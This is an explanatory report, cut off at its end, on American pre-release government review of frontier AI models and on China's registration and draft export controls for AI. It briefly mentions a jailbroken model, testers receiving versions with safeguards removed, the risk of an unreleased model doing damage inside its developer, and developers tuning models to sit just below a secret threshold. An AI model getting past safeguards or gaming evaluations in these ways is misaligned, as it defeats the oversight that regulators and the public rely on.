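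The director of the NSA decides which models count as *covered frontier models*, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A developer can ask whether a model it is still working on would qualify. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners.

The order's 30 days are counted back from the date when selected organizations get the model, although many reports describe them as 30 days before public release. If a developer wants selected banks and hospitals to have its model on 1 March, the government could have access from 30 January. The public would probably get the model later.

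The order covers only cyber capabilities, so it provides no test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. CAISI has separate testing agreements with developers, which are also voluntary, and signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* notes that developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. This lets testers see what a model could do for someone who got past the safeguards.

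The order doesn't require developers to submit models, set a pass mark, or specify what should happen if officials find a problem. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to identify the risks.

The order also contains a promise that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing them. The promise covers only that section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including export controls. A third clause denies anyone a right to enforce the order against the government. Lutnick could therefore require a licence ten days later without contradicting the text, and Anthropic could not have relied on the promise in court.

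### The release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed GPT-5.6 with Lutnick on 24 June, while both of Anthropic's models were still offline. Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the new model, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy asked OpenAI to release it first to a small group of government-approved partners.

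Axios calls this the first time the American government has asked a developer to restrict a model before its launch. It nearly did so in the spring, when the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give an earlier version of Mythos to 70 more organisations, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*.

A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's results give some support to that comparison. On ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, was competitive with the earlier version of Mythos while producing about a third as much text. Sol also found flaws in the code behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, but did not turn them into a complete working attack by itself.

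#### Approval customer by customer

*The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Altman told employees the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". OpenAI's public announcement on 26 June, *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026), was milder. The company said it was starting with trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government".

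Giving officials a list of names is different from waiting for them to approve each one. Altman's description is probably closer to what happened, because Quartz (2026) also calls the roughly 20 partners government-vetted.

OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. The company agreed to it because it saw the process as the best way to reach a broad release within weeks.

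The evidence of a threat is less direct. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* cites a source who says Washington warned OpenAI not to release the model without approval. Techopedia says Lutnick gave the warning in a call to Altman. Neither account specifies a penalty, but Lutnick had sent his letter to Anthropic twelve days earlier, so he hardly needed to mention one.

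#### General release

CAISI evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Altman said that Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross were involved. He described a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them.

OpenAI announced the launch date late on 7 July (Holmberg 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*) and began widening the preview worldwide. It released all three models to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. No conditions like the promises Anthropic made to Lutnick seem to have become public.

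Quartz reports that the administration approved the release. A White House official disputed this in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies". This is legally correct, since nobody had ordered OpenAI to wait, but it is hard to reconcile with Altman's description of officials approving each customer.

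### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and other companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, reviewed the framework at a meeting on 4 August. The White House declined to publish it, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still secret on 10 September.

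Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) outlines the framework, based on several anonymous sources. The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes open models. Officials from several agencies review each model, which must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it.

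The framework also limits employees' access during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, thinks this limit may apply to the developer's own staff. If so, a review could slow the developer's research as well as delay the launch, because companies use unreleased models in their own research. The limit could also reduce the risk of an unreleased model doing damage from inside the company that made it, a risk that governments usually overlook.

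Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. This makes the tests more realistic, because developers often add safeguards late. But it leaves less time to fix a serious problem before the planned launch.

### Later American releases

Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

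OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI first offered it to a limited set of organisations and planned to add paying users within days, but kept the strongest hacking capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) explains that this gave businesses time to address weaknesses in their systems.

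OpenAI rates Astra as more dangerous than GPT-5.6, which did not reach the critical level. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) presents the precautions as the company's own and doesn't mention a government request. Officials may have reviewed Astra quietly under the new framework. OpenAI may also have learned to stage its releases before being asked.

GPT-5.6 seems to be the only release up to early December 2026 for which officials are publicly known to have approved customers in advance without a formal order. They may also have intervened in later releases, because reviews under the framework can be secret. Officials also told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

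In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the testing centre, now renamed CAISSI, were informally answering to a White House office. This arrangement makes it harder to know whether a future review reflects the testers' technical judgement or the administration's relations with a company.

The White House has otherwise continued to prefer agreements to rules. On 29 September it announced an accord with the AI industry, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Trump has called the accord "morally binding".

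On 15 October a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force commissioned a report on AI risks at its first meeting but did not discuss new laws or rules.

### Emil Michael's case for export controls

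Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the task force, gave an interview to The Information the day after that meeting. Asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, he said they were. Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, summarises his reasons:

- The government had previously restricted exports of encryption and foreigners' use of certain technologies.
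- It had already shown that it would act. Michael said that Anthropic refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours.

He added that the executive branch has many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department.

Encryption rules are a weaker precedent than Michael suggests, because the government relaxed them after an appeals court panel found them unconstitutional. A source close to Anthropic also disputes his account of the June order. But his argument is more about whether the order worked than whether it was lawful, and Anthropic did take its models offline the same evening.

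Michael is also responsible for the system through which developers will report hacks, jailbreaks and other incidents to the government. The task force's leaders have warned companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification". But a report of a jailbreak led to the June order, so a developer that reports promptly may give officials grounds for another. The warning could therefore make companies less willing to look for flaws or to describe them candidly. The government would reduce this problem by promising not to use export controls against a company that reports a flaw and starts fixing it.

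### Whether the American review is voluntary

The administration's defenders can cite the text of the executive order and companies' behavior. OpenAI began working with officials on GPT-5.6 before Anthropic withdrew its models, and Google handed over a model without public dispute. Altman also saw a commercial reason to cooperate. He said a company that wants broad access to powerful models needs to be confident in its safety claims, or "the world is going to get uncomfortable very fast".

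An informal process can also be quick. GPT-5.6 spent less than two weeks in its restricted preview, whereas a licensing law might take years to pass and could soon be out of date. Secrecy may also be justified, because a published test of hacking ability could help a developer train its model to score just below the threshold.

Two critics of the system object to its secrecy but disagree about what else is wrong with it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, calls it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expects it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations is worried that companies can ignore what officials ask for. Forlini reports that McGuire thinks "secret, voluntary rules" are no way to regulate such an important technology.

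Many smaller developers were not at the August meeting and don't know whether the framework covers their models. Nolan reports that some companies working on open models fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, wants a civilian agency to run the reviews so that the public can question them.

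The law firm HSF Kramer makes the strongest argument that the review is not really voluntary, which is that a developer that declines to take part risks a sudden export control just before or after launch. The June order is imperfect evidence for this because it came even though Anthropic, as the firm also notes, had given the government a preview of its model and cooperated with it.

The framework therefore seems legally voluntary, and a developer with an ordinary model can probably ignore it. A company whose model can hack about as well as Mythos has much less choice once a senior official makes a direct request. The government's theory that remote use of a model counts as an export may well be wrong, but a developer could lose weeks of sales before a court ruled on it. No American company has openly refused such a request and released its model anyway, so it is unclear how officials would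 respond.

This pressure works only on companies that need the American government's goodwill. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for advanced Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen.

State laws add other duties. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not require them to get permission before releasing a model.

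### China's registration of generative AI services

China's review is compulsory, but it has a different purpose. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to companies whose services generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. Officials interpret this condition broadly enough to include almost any public chatbot.

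A company must file with the regulator and, in practice, cannot launch until the regulator accepts the filing. Baidu, for example, unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until 31 August, when officials cleared the first group of services.

The company first tests its own service or hires someone to do so. It sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, which reviews them and passes the application to the national regulator. Officials can also test the model with their own questions. A company building an app on a model that someone else has already filed can usually follow a simpler local procedure.

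A technical standard from 2024, the basis for a later national standard, lists 31 risks. They include content that undermines the state or "core socialist values", discrimination, violations of privacy and copyright, and unreliable answers. The company has to check its training data and then run three tests on the model's answers:

1. From a bank of at least 2,000 questions, it draws at least 1,000. At least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable.
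2. It draws at least 300 questions that the model should refuse to answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of them.
3. It draws at least 300 questions that the model should answer, including some on sensitive subjects such as Chinese politics and history. The model may refuse no more than 5 percent of them.

The last two tests have 300 questions each, and the model can answer at most 15 forbidden questions and refuse at most 15 permitted ones. Without the third test, a developer could pass the second by making its model refuse anything about politics.

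The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, and the total passed 500 in 2025. The system hasn't prevented Chinese companies from launching large numbers of chatbots, although these figures don't include services that companies delayed, changed or abandoned because of it.

The American review mainly examines how a model could help a skilled attacker, while the Chinese tests mostly concern the answers ordinary users receive. Both can delay a release, but neither is an export control. China's filing rules apply to services open to the public in mainland China, regardless of the users' nationality. A company in Shenzhen that offers a chatbot only to customers in Brazil doesn't have to file it under these rules. Filing the same chatbot and launching it in China wouldn't give the company permission to transfer the underlying technology to a Brazilian partner.

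## China's line between transferring AI technology and selling access to it

A Chinese developer must consult the technology export catalogue, which MOFCOM and the science ministry maintain, before transferring its technology abroad. In October 2026 the two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue. Under their draft, a company would need a licence to give a foreign customer a copy of one of China's most advanced models, but not to sell that customer access to the model over the internet.

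### How the catalogue works

Most technologies in the catalogue are restricted rather than prohibited, so a company can export them with a licence. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated the version now in force. The catalogue doesn't explain how officials decide on restricted exports, as CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* notes, but other regulations do.

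Suppose a developer in Hangzhou wants to license a restricted technology to a cloud company in Saudi Arabia. JETRO describes the procedure:

1. The developer applies to the provincial commerce department for a *letter of intent*. Officials review both the trade and the technology, and have 30 working days to decide.
2. Once it has the letter, the developer can sign a contract with the Saudi company.
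3. The developer then applies for the licence itself. It submits a copy of the contract, a list of the technical documents it will hand over, and proof of both parties' legal status. Officials have another 15 working days.

The two reviews can take 45 working days in total, not counting the negotiations in between. Officials have the same time to decide on a dual-use licence, but they can take longer if the export seriously affects national security. Each catalogue licence covers one contract, and the developer has to apply again if the main terms change. This could be awkward for AI companies, which often replace their models within months.

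Officials can refuse an export on broad grounds. In the trade review, they ask whether the export fits China's trade and industrial policies, helps the economy and respects the country's international commitments. In the technical review, they ask whether it endangers national security and whether it fits policies on science and industry. They could therefore refuse the Saudi contract because it would help a commercial competitor, even if they saw no military risk.

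A company that exports a restricted technology without a licence can face criminal charges. In less serious cases, officials can issue a warning, confiscate the proceeds and impose a fine.

### TikTok's recommendation algorithm

The catalogue first became important for AI in 2020. That August, President Trump signed an order banning transactions with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, effective after 45 days. He also ordered the company to sell TikTok's American business. On 28 August, three weeks after the first order, MOFCOM added several AI technologies to the restricted list. Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China* quotes two of them, "artificial intelligence interactive interface technology" and "personalized information push service technology based on data analysis".

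The second of these describes what makes TikTok successful, so neither ministry had to mention the app by name. TikTok learns from what each person watches to choose the next video. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told the state news agency Xinhua that ByteDance should consider whether to suspend negotiations with American buyers. ByteDance applied for an export licence in September, but no decision seems to have become public. American courts blocked the ban, and President Biden revoked the order in June 2021.

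The question came up again in 2024, when Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American business or see the app banned. The two governments agreed on the outline of a deal in September 2025. A senior Chinese internet official said the deal included a licence to use the algorithm, and that the Chinese government would review the export of the technology under Chinese law. When the deal closed in January 2026, ByteDance kept just under 20 percent of a new American joint venture, which retrains the algorithm on American users' data.

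ByteDance was thus able to license the algorithm without selling it. The catalogue probably helped Beijing insist on this, because both a sale and a licence would count as exports of restricted technology. But its effect is hard to separate from that of the other issues the two governments were negotiating at the time, including tariffs and rare earths. The case is also weak evidence of how officials apply the catalogue to an ordinary company.

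### The revisions of 2023 and 2025

MOFCOM and the science ministry published a draft of the next revision on 30 December 2022 and adopted the final version in December 2023. They cut the catalogue from 164 entries to 134, but banned exports of technology for making rare-earth magnets. The entry on personalised recommendation stayed on the restricted list.

The July 2025 revision was smaller. JETRO reports that the ministries removed techniques of traditional Chinese architecture, to share them more widely, and rewrote an entry on smelting metals. They also added the entry on battery materials, which CSET interprets as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in these technologies.

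None of these revisions prohibited the export of an AI technology. Clifford Chance found AI entries only on the restricted list, so the October 2026 draft would introduce the first bans.

### The consultations of summer 2026

The first signs of the draft were press reports about private meetings. Reuters reported in July 2026 that Chinese authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance, the model developer Z.ai and other companies about restricting foreigners' access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a reprint of a later Reuters article, also mentions these talks.

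The Financial Times also reported on proposals under review. According to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*, which summarises that report, officials asked the industry about:

- controls on models and training data;
- barring foreign companies such as Qualcomm and TSMC from producing advanced chips based on designs by Huawei, Alibaba or ByteDance;
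- closer supervision of foreign takeovers of Chinese companies with strategic technology, especially AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

TechRepublic adds that the measures could become part of the next revision of the catalogue.

If the reports are accurate, officials had dropped or softened some of the toughest ideas by October. The draft does not restrict foreigners' access to models over the internet. It also offers automatic licences to Chinese companies that send their chip designs abroad for manufacture, which is nearly the opposite of stopping TSMC from making the chips. MOFCOM says it consulted major companies before publishing the draft, and those companies had an obvious interest in keeping their foreign customers and their chip supply.

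### The draft of 16 October 2026

MOFCOM and the science ministry proposed 40 additions to the catalogue in Announcement No. 48. AI accounts for 23 of them, solar power for 12 and biomedicine for 5. The ministries would prohibit exports of 14 of the technologies and restrict exports of the other 26. They accepted comments until 15 November.

Only a duty to register exports took effect in October. The bans and licence requirements will not apply until the catalogue is final. Some headlines, including *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026), gave the impression that the controls had already begun.

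The table shows the main AI entries. Its sources are MOFCOM's explanation, as reproduced in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026); *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), a Chinese magazine's account of the annex; and Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

| Area | Export prohibited | Export restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on China's core data | Models trained on important data; core technology of models that reach any one of three thresholds |
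| Agents | High-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Agents that reach set levels of planning, cooperation, tool use or real-time decision-making |
| Hacking | AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities |
| Chips | | Design of advanced processors, flash storage and memory |
| Computing clusters | | Technology for connecting and managing very large numbers of AI chips |
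| Information processing | | Several technologies, including recognising people by their voices |

#### Large models

The ban on models trained on *core data* and the restriction on those trained on *important data* apply to models of any size. Both terms come from Chinese data law. Core data concern national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. Important data are a broader category of data that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if leaked or misused.

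A small model trained on detailed records of the national power grid, for example, could be harder to export than a much larger one trained on public web pages. Restricting exports based on training data makes sense because a model can sometimes reproduce parts of that data. But a foreign customer would have trouble checking whether a ban applies, since developers rarely publish their training data in full.

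For other models, what matters is size or performance. The core technology of a large model is restricted if the model meets any one of these conditions:

- training took at least 10^26 operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights;
- its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The first threshold is the same as in the American government's now-abandoned control on model weights. On its own, it would miss many large Chinese models because they use only a fraction of their parameters to process each token, or fragment of text. A common rule of thumb is that training computation equals six times the number of parameters used per token times the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 2 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10^24 operations. That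 is less than a tenth of the first threshold, but the model would still meet the second.

According to 荣, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. Anyone can download most of these models, and the draft exempts technology already in the public domain. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so Baidu would need a licence to transfer it.

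The ranking is the strangest of the three conditions. A developer can count its model's parameters, but the model's rank depends on its competitors and on which test officials use. A model could be restricted when its developer applies for a licence and unrestricted a month later, because two American companies have released better ones. However, a ranking keeps up with progress, whereas a fixed number soon becomes outdated. The ranking also covers small, efficient models that the other two conditions would miss.

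#### Agents

The draft has two sets of conditions for agents. Under the first, an agent is restricted if it reaches any one of these levels:

- **Planning:** it can divide a task into a chain of at least 20 subtasks, with 80 percent accuracy in dividing them and 90 percent success in completing them.
- **Cooperation:** at least 60 agents can work at once, take no more than twice as long as a single agent and reach 85 percent consistency.
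- **Tool use:** it supports at least 200 outside tools, chooses the right one 90 percent of the time, and succeeds 90 percent of the time when it has to combine three or more.

The planning level is lower than it sounds. An agent that completes each subtask with 90 percent probability, independently of the others, will complete a chain of 20 only about 12 percent of the time. Many agents on sale in 2026 can probably do better. 荣 expects the first set to affect the workplace agents of Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu if these companies transfer or install them abroad.

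The second set is for fast decisions in changing situations. An agent has to meet all three conditions:

1. It can plan at least 20 steps ahead or run at least 10 agents at once.
2. It controls at least 10 units and makes complex decisions within 200 milliseconds.
3. It beats more than 90 percent of humans on standard tests of strategic play.

Such an agent could direct a group of drones or play a video game. 荣 points out that game-playing systems from Tencent and NetEase already beat nearly all human players. The companies could still sell their games abroad, but they would need a licence to transfer the decision-making technology behind them.

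A restricted agent becomes prohibited if its developer built it specifically or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. This resembles an end-use control, but it depends on what the agent was built for rather than how the foreign buyer will use it. An agent built to run China's power grid would be prohibited even if a hospital in Kenya wanted to use it to schedule appointments.

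#### Chips and computing clusters

The chip entries cover designs for chips made with 14-nanometre or finer processes, combined with features such as floating-point computing or advanced packaging. They include 2.5D designs, which place chips side by side on a shared base, and 3D designs, which stack them. 荣 considers the thresholds fairly low. Leading manufacturers introduced 14-nanometre chips more than ten years ago.

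MOFCOM says that the controls do not cover products made with the listed technologies. Huawei could therefore sell finished chips in Malaysia without a catalogue licence, but it would need one to give a Malaysian company the design. The United States has mostly worried about China obtaining finished chips, while the Chinese draft is aimed at foreigners obtaining the ability to make them.

For systems with at least 10,000 AI chips, the cluster entries cover the fast connections between the chips, the software that schedules their communication, and methods to keep training going when some chips fail. A Chinese company would need a licence to supply a complete computing centre of this size to a customer in the Middle East, or to sell the source code of the software that manages it. If the company builds and operates the centre itself, it can use an automatic licence.

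### Why access is outside the controls

MOFCOM's spokesperson said, in an explanation reproduced by 华尔街见闻, that an activity counts as an export of restricted technology if it involves transferring that technology out of China. This follows the definition in the older regulations on technology trade. The following table applies this test to a restricted model.

| What the Chinese company does | Example | Treatment under the draft |
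|---|---|---|
| Offers API access | A shop in São Paulo connects its customer service to a model in Beijing | No licence |
| Offers an app or website | A student in Madrid asks a chatbot for help with homework | No licence |
| Offers software as a service | An accountant in Lagos uses an online program with the model built in | No licence |
| Puts a lightweight version on a device | A phone sold in India runs a compressed model without an internet connection | No licence |
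| Runs the model in its own cloud abroad | The developer copies the model to its data centre in Singapore | Licence needed, possibly automatic |
| Installs the model on a customer's computers abroad | A Saudi bank runs the model itself | Licence needed |

The student in Madrid receives only answers, but the Saudi bank could study its copy, adapt it, pass it on or keep using it after a dispute with the supplier.

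This position is similar to the American government's view of cloud software in 2014, but very different from its view of Anthropic's models in June 2026. There is also a commercial reason for it, since Chinese companies can keep earning money abroad. AsiaOne notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba could continue to expand while Beijing gains more oversight of sensitive transfers.

MOFCOM's transfer test doesn't fully account for where China draws the line. A lightweight model on a phone in India needs no licence, even though it has left China. Officials probably consider compressed models too weak to matter, which is reasonable as a policy but has little to do with whether a transfer took place.

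A company that sells only access to its model can still need a licence if it hosts the model abroad. Many companies prefer to run a model near its users, because the answers arrive faster and some customers want their data kept in the region. If Alibaba serves Indonesians from Singapore, selling them access needs no licence, but copying the model to Singapore does. MOFCOM offers automatic licences for "relatively controllable" arrangements such as a company's own cloud, and says these will basically let companies export as soon as they report. Companies will depend on officials to keep that promise, particularly during a dispute with the country where the servers are.

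Foreign competitors could also use API access to copy a model's abilities through distillation. MOFCOM mentions no limit in its explanation on how many answers a customer may collect. If Chinese officials fear losing a lead in AI, this looks like a large gap, although Chinese companies can close suspicious accounts themselves.

It is also unclear whether companies may sell access to a prohibited model, because MOFCOM specifically exempted access to *restricted* models. A model trained on core data would not leave China when a foreigner used it through an API, so the transfer test suggests that selling access would be allowed too. But the model's answers might reveal some of the data, so a cautious company would ask regulators first.

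The ministries did not treat transfers the same way throughout the draft. For certain platforms used to develop gene therapies, they would ban only the transfer of ownership. Companies could still license these platforms to foreigners without any export control, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). By contrast, an AI developer would generally need permission to license a restricted model to a foreign company that would run the model itself. The reason for the difference may be commercial, since Chinese drug companies earn large sums from foreign licences.

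### Registration since 16 October

The ministries didn't want to wait for the final catalogue before finding out who was exporting what. Since 16 October, companies have had to register on a MOFCOM website before exporting any of the 40 technologies. The duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. MOFCOM's announcement lists four cases in which a company must register:

1. It transfers ownership of the technology to someone abroad.
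2. It licenses technology in China for use abroad.
3. The owner of technology in China, or whoever actually controls it, changes to a foreign party.
4. MOFCOM specifically tells it to register.

The third case can apply even if no file leaves the country. If an American investor bought control of an agent developer in Shenzhen, the developer would have to register even though its engineers and computers stayed there. 荣 connects the tighter policy to Meta's failed purchase of Manus, an agent developer that had moved from China to Singapore.

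A company that copies its own model to its own servers in Singapore doesn't clearly fall into any of the first three cases, unless it licenses the model to a subsidiary there. MOFCOM leaves exporters to judge whether a technology is covered, and invites them to ask if they have trouble.

The form must include the exporter, recipient, destination, technology and its purpose, and the expected value of the deal. Exporters must also register exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October. For example, a company that had promised a foreign partner technical documents in five instalments and delivered two by that date would have to register before sending the rest.

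The announcement describes no approval stage, so registration is different from a licence. Registration appears to cover even the technologies that the ministries want to ban, because those bans are not yet in force. Other Chinese laws on military technology, state secrets and data still apply, and MOFCOM says one purpose of registration is to prevent potential export risks. Registering therefore wouldn't make it safe for a company to send a foreign army an agent built for Chinese defence.

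#### What DeepSeek and MiniMax received

DeepSeek and MiniMax were the first companies reported to have registered. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, reported their registration on 22 October. Reports differ on what they obtained. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) calls it state approval, while *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) translates the post's wording as "open-source and overseas licensing rights".

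The Chinese wording is more modest and doesn't mention approval. 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) says the companies had carried out the registration procedure and completed open-sourcing and overseas licensing. That fits the announcement better, though officials may have asked questions in private before letting the companies proceed. Neither company immediately replied to Reuters' request for comment.

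People around the world were already using DeepSeek's models before registration. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that registration matters for transferring, licensing or deploying the technology abroad. For example, a German cloud company that wanted to run one of DeepSeek's unpublished models on its own servers would need a licence from DeepSeek, which would have to register the deal first.

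The post doesn't seem to include a promise that every later model will pass as easily. Companies should generally register each deal separately, although they can combine several technologies for the same recipient in one form. Once the catalogue is final, the same deal with the German company might need a licence. The two registrations show that at least some well-known companies could complete the process within a week. But state media chose these examples to reassure people, and companies that ran into difficulties would have had little reason to say so publicly.

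#### Status in December 2026

The ministries do not seem to have adopted the revised catalogue by early December 2026, so the registration duty still applies and the 23 AI entries remain proposals. Adoption has no obvious deadline. Of the two earlier revisions, the one that began with the December 2022 draft (translated in CSET 2023) is the better guide to timing, and its final text appeared almost a year after the draft.

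If the ministries take as long as they did last time, they will finish in the autumn of 2027. They may be quicker this time because they have already discussed the plans with companies, but registration gives them much of the information they want in the meantime, so they have less reason to hurry. An AI company planning a foreign licensing deal for next year would be wise to assume that it will need a licence, but not to rely on the exact thresholds, which the ministries can still change.

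### Beijing's reasons and other explanations

MOFCOM mainly cites safety. It says criminals, terrorists or other hostile groups could use AI that writes and alters malicious code to attack critical infrastructure, military systems and government networks. It also says it wants to keep AI under human control. These worries are probably sincere. AsiaOne reports that the hacking abilities of models like Anthropic's Mythos have alarmed Beijing, and last September China and the United States set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents with advanced AI.

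MOFCOM also describes the revision as routine, noting that it has adjusted the catalogue several times since 2001, that other major economies have similar controls, and that the draft does not single out any country. Ren Qing, a partner at a Beijing law firm, says in China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) that the additions are limited to core, foundational and advanced technologies and would not unduly disrupt cooperation with other countries. According to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026), Chinese AI companies expanding abroad would face more clearly defined restrictions.

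Safety explains some entries in the draft much better than others. It is a clear reason to ban exports of software that invents new malicious code, but it is harder to see why a model should become dangerous by reaching tenth place in a world ranking, or why the draft includes methods for making solar panels. MOFCOM says that solar technology has growing uses in space and defence, but China also dominates the industry and has a lot to lose if competitors learn its methods.

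Chinese commentators are more open about this. Cui Fan, who commented on the TikTok case in 2020, told Global Times that updating the catalogue would help prevent foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced technologies. He complained that certain countries hold back China's research while forcing it to transfer its own technology. Other analysts told the newspaper that China used to depend on imported technology but now also exports it, so it needs rules to stop core technologies from leaving the country.

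A third explanation is bargaining power. 荣 writes that the list gives China both bargaining chips and a bottom line in international negotiations over AI. Beijing used rare earths this way in 2025, and the TikTok entry worked similarly. A threat to withhold AI technology would be weaker, since American companies have better models of their own and can download many of the Chinese ones. It might matter more to countries that want to build their own AI industries with Chinese help. China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and MOFCOM has given countries a reason to join by promising extra support for technology exports that members need to work together.

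The draft may also reflect longer-term planning. In a June 2026 summary for Sinica Podcast, the research firm Trivium discussed a paper by some of China's top state scientists on how to choose technologies for export restrictions. Trivium concluded that Beijing's senior technical advisers were fundamentally rethinking how China manages exports of industrial technology. The paper appeared in March, before the American order against Anthropic, so the October draft is unlikely to be only a reply to that order.

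Officials may have had all of these motives, since the 40 technologies need not all be controlled for the same reason. The entries on malicious code and sensitive agents look like security measures, while the model thresholds and chip designs look more like measures to protect an industry. Commercial advantage was probably not the only concern, however, because officials offered automatic licences for publishing AI technology openly, which would let competitors obtain it for free.

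## Published research and freely downloadable models

A government gains little by requiring an export licence for something foreigners can already obtain freely. The American and Chinese systems both mostly exclude technology that is already public, including the weights of open models. They differ more in how they treat a developer's first public release of a model.

### What the American rules exclude

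Under the EAR, technology and software are *published* once the public can obtain them and freely pass them on. Release through journals, public libraries, open conferences or public websites qualifies. Published technology is generally not subject to the EAR, so the Entity List doesn't apply to it. An American engineer can email the weights of an open model to Huawei without a licence. She could still need a licence to help a foreign military-intelligence agency use the weights, because BIS also controls that kind of support.

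Some developers attach conditions to their weights. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. Such a limit on use probably doesn't stop the weights from counting as published, but a ban on sharing copies would.

Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that developers of open-weight models rarely also share their training data and code. Training code that a company keeps private is still subject to the EAR, even if the company has published the model's weights.

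A related exclusion covers *fundamental research*, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. A Chinese doctoral student in Michigan can work on such a project without a deemed-export licence for its results, even before publication. The university loses this exclusion if it accepts a sponsor's restrictions on publication.

BIS has made two exceptions to the exclusion for published technology:

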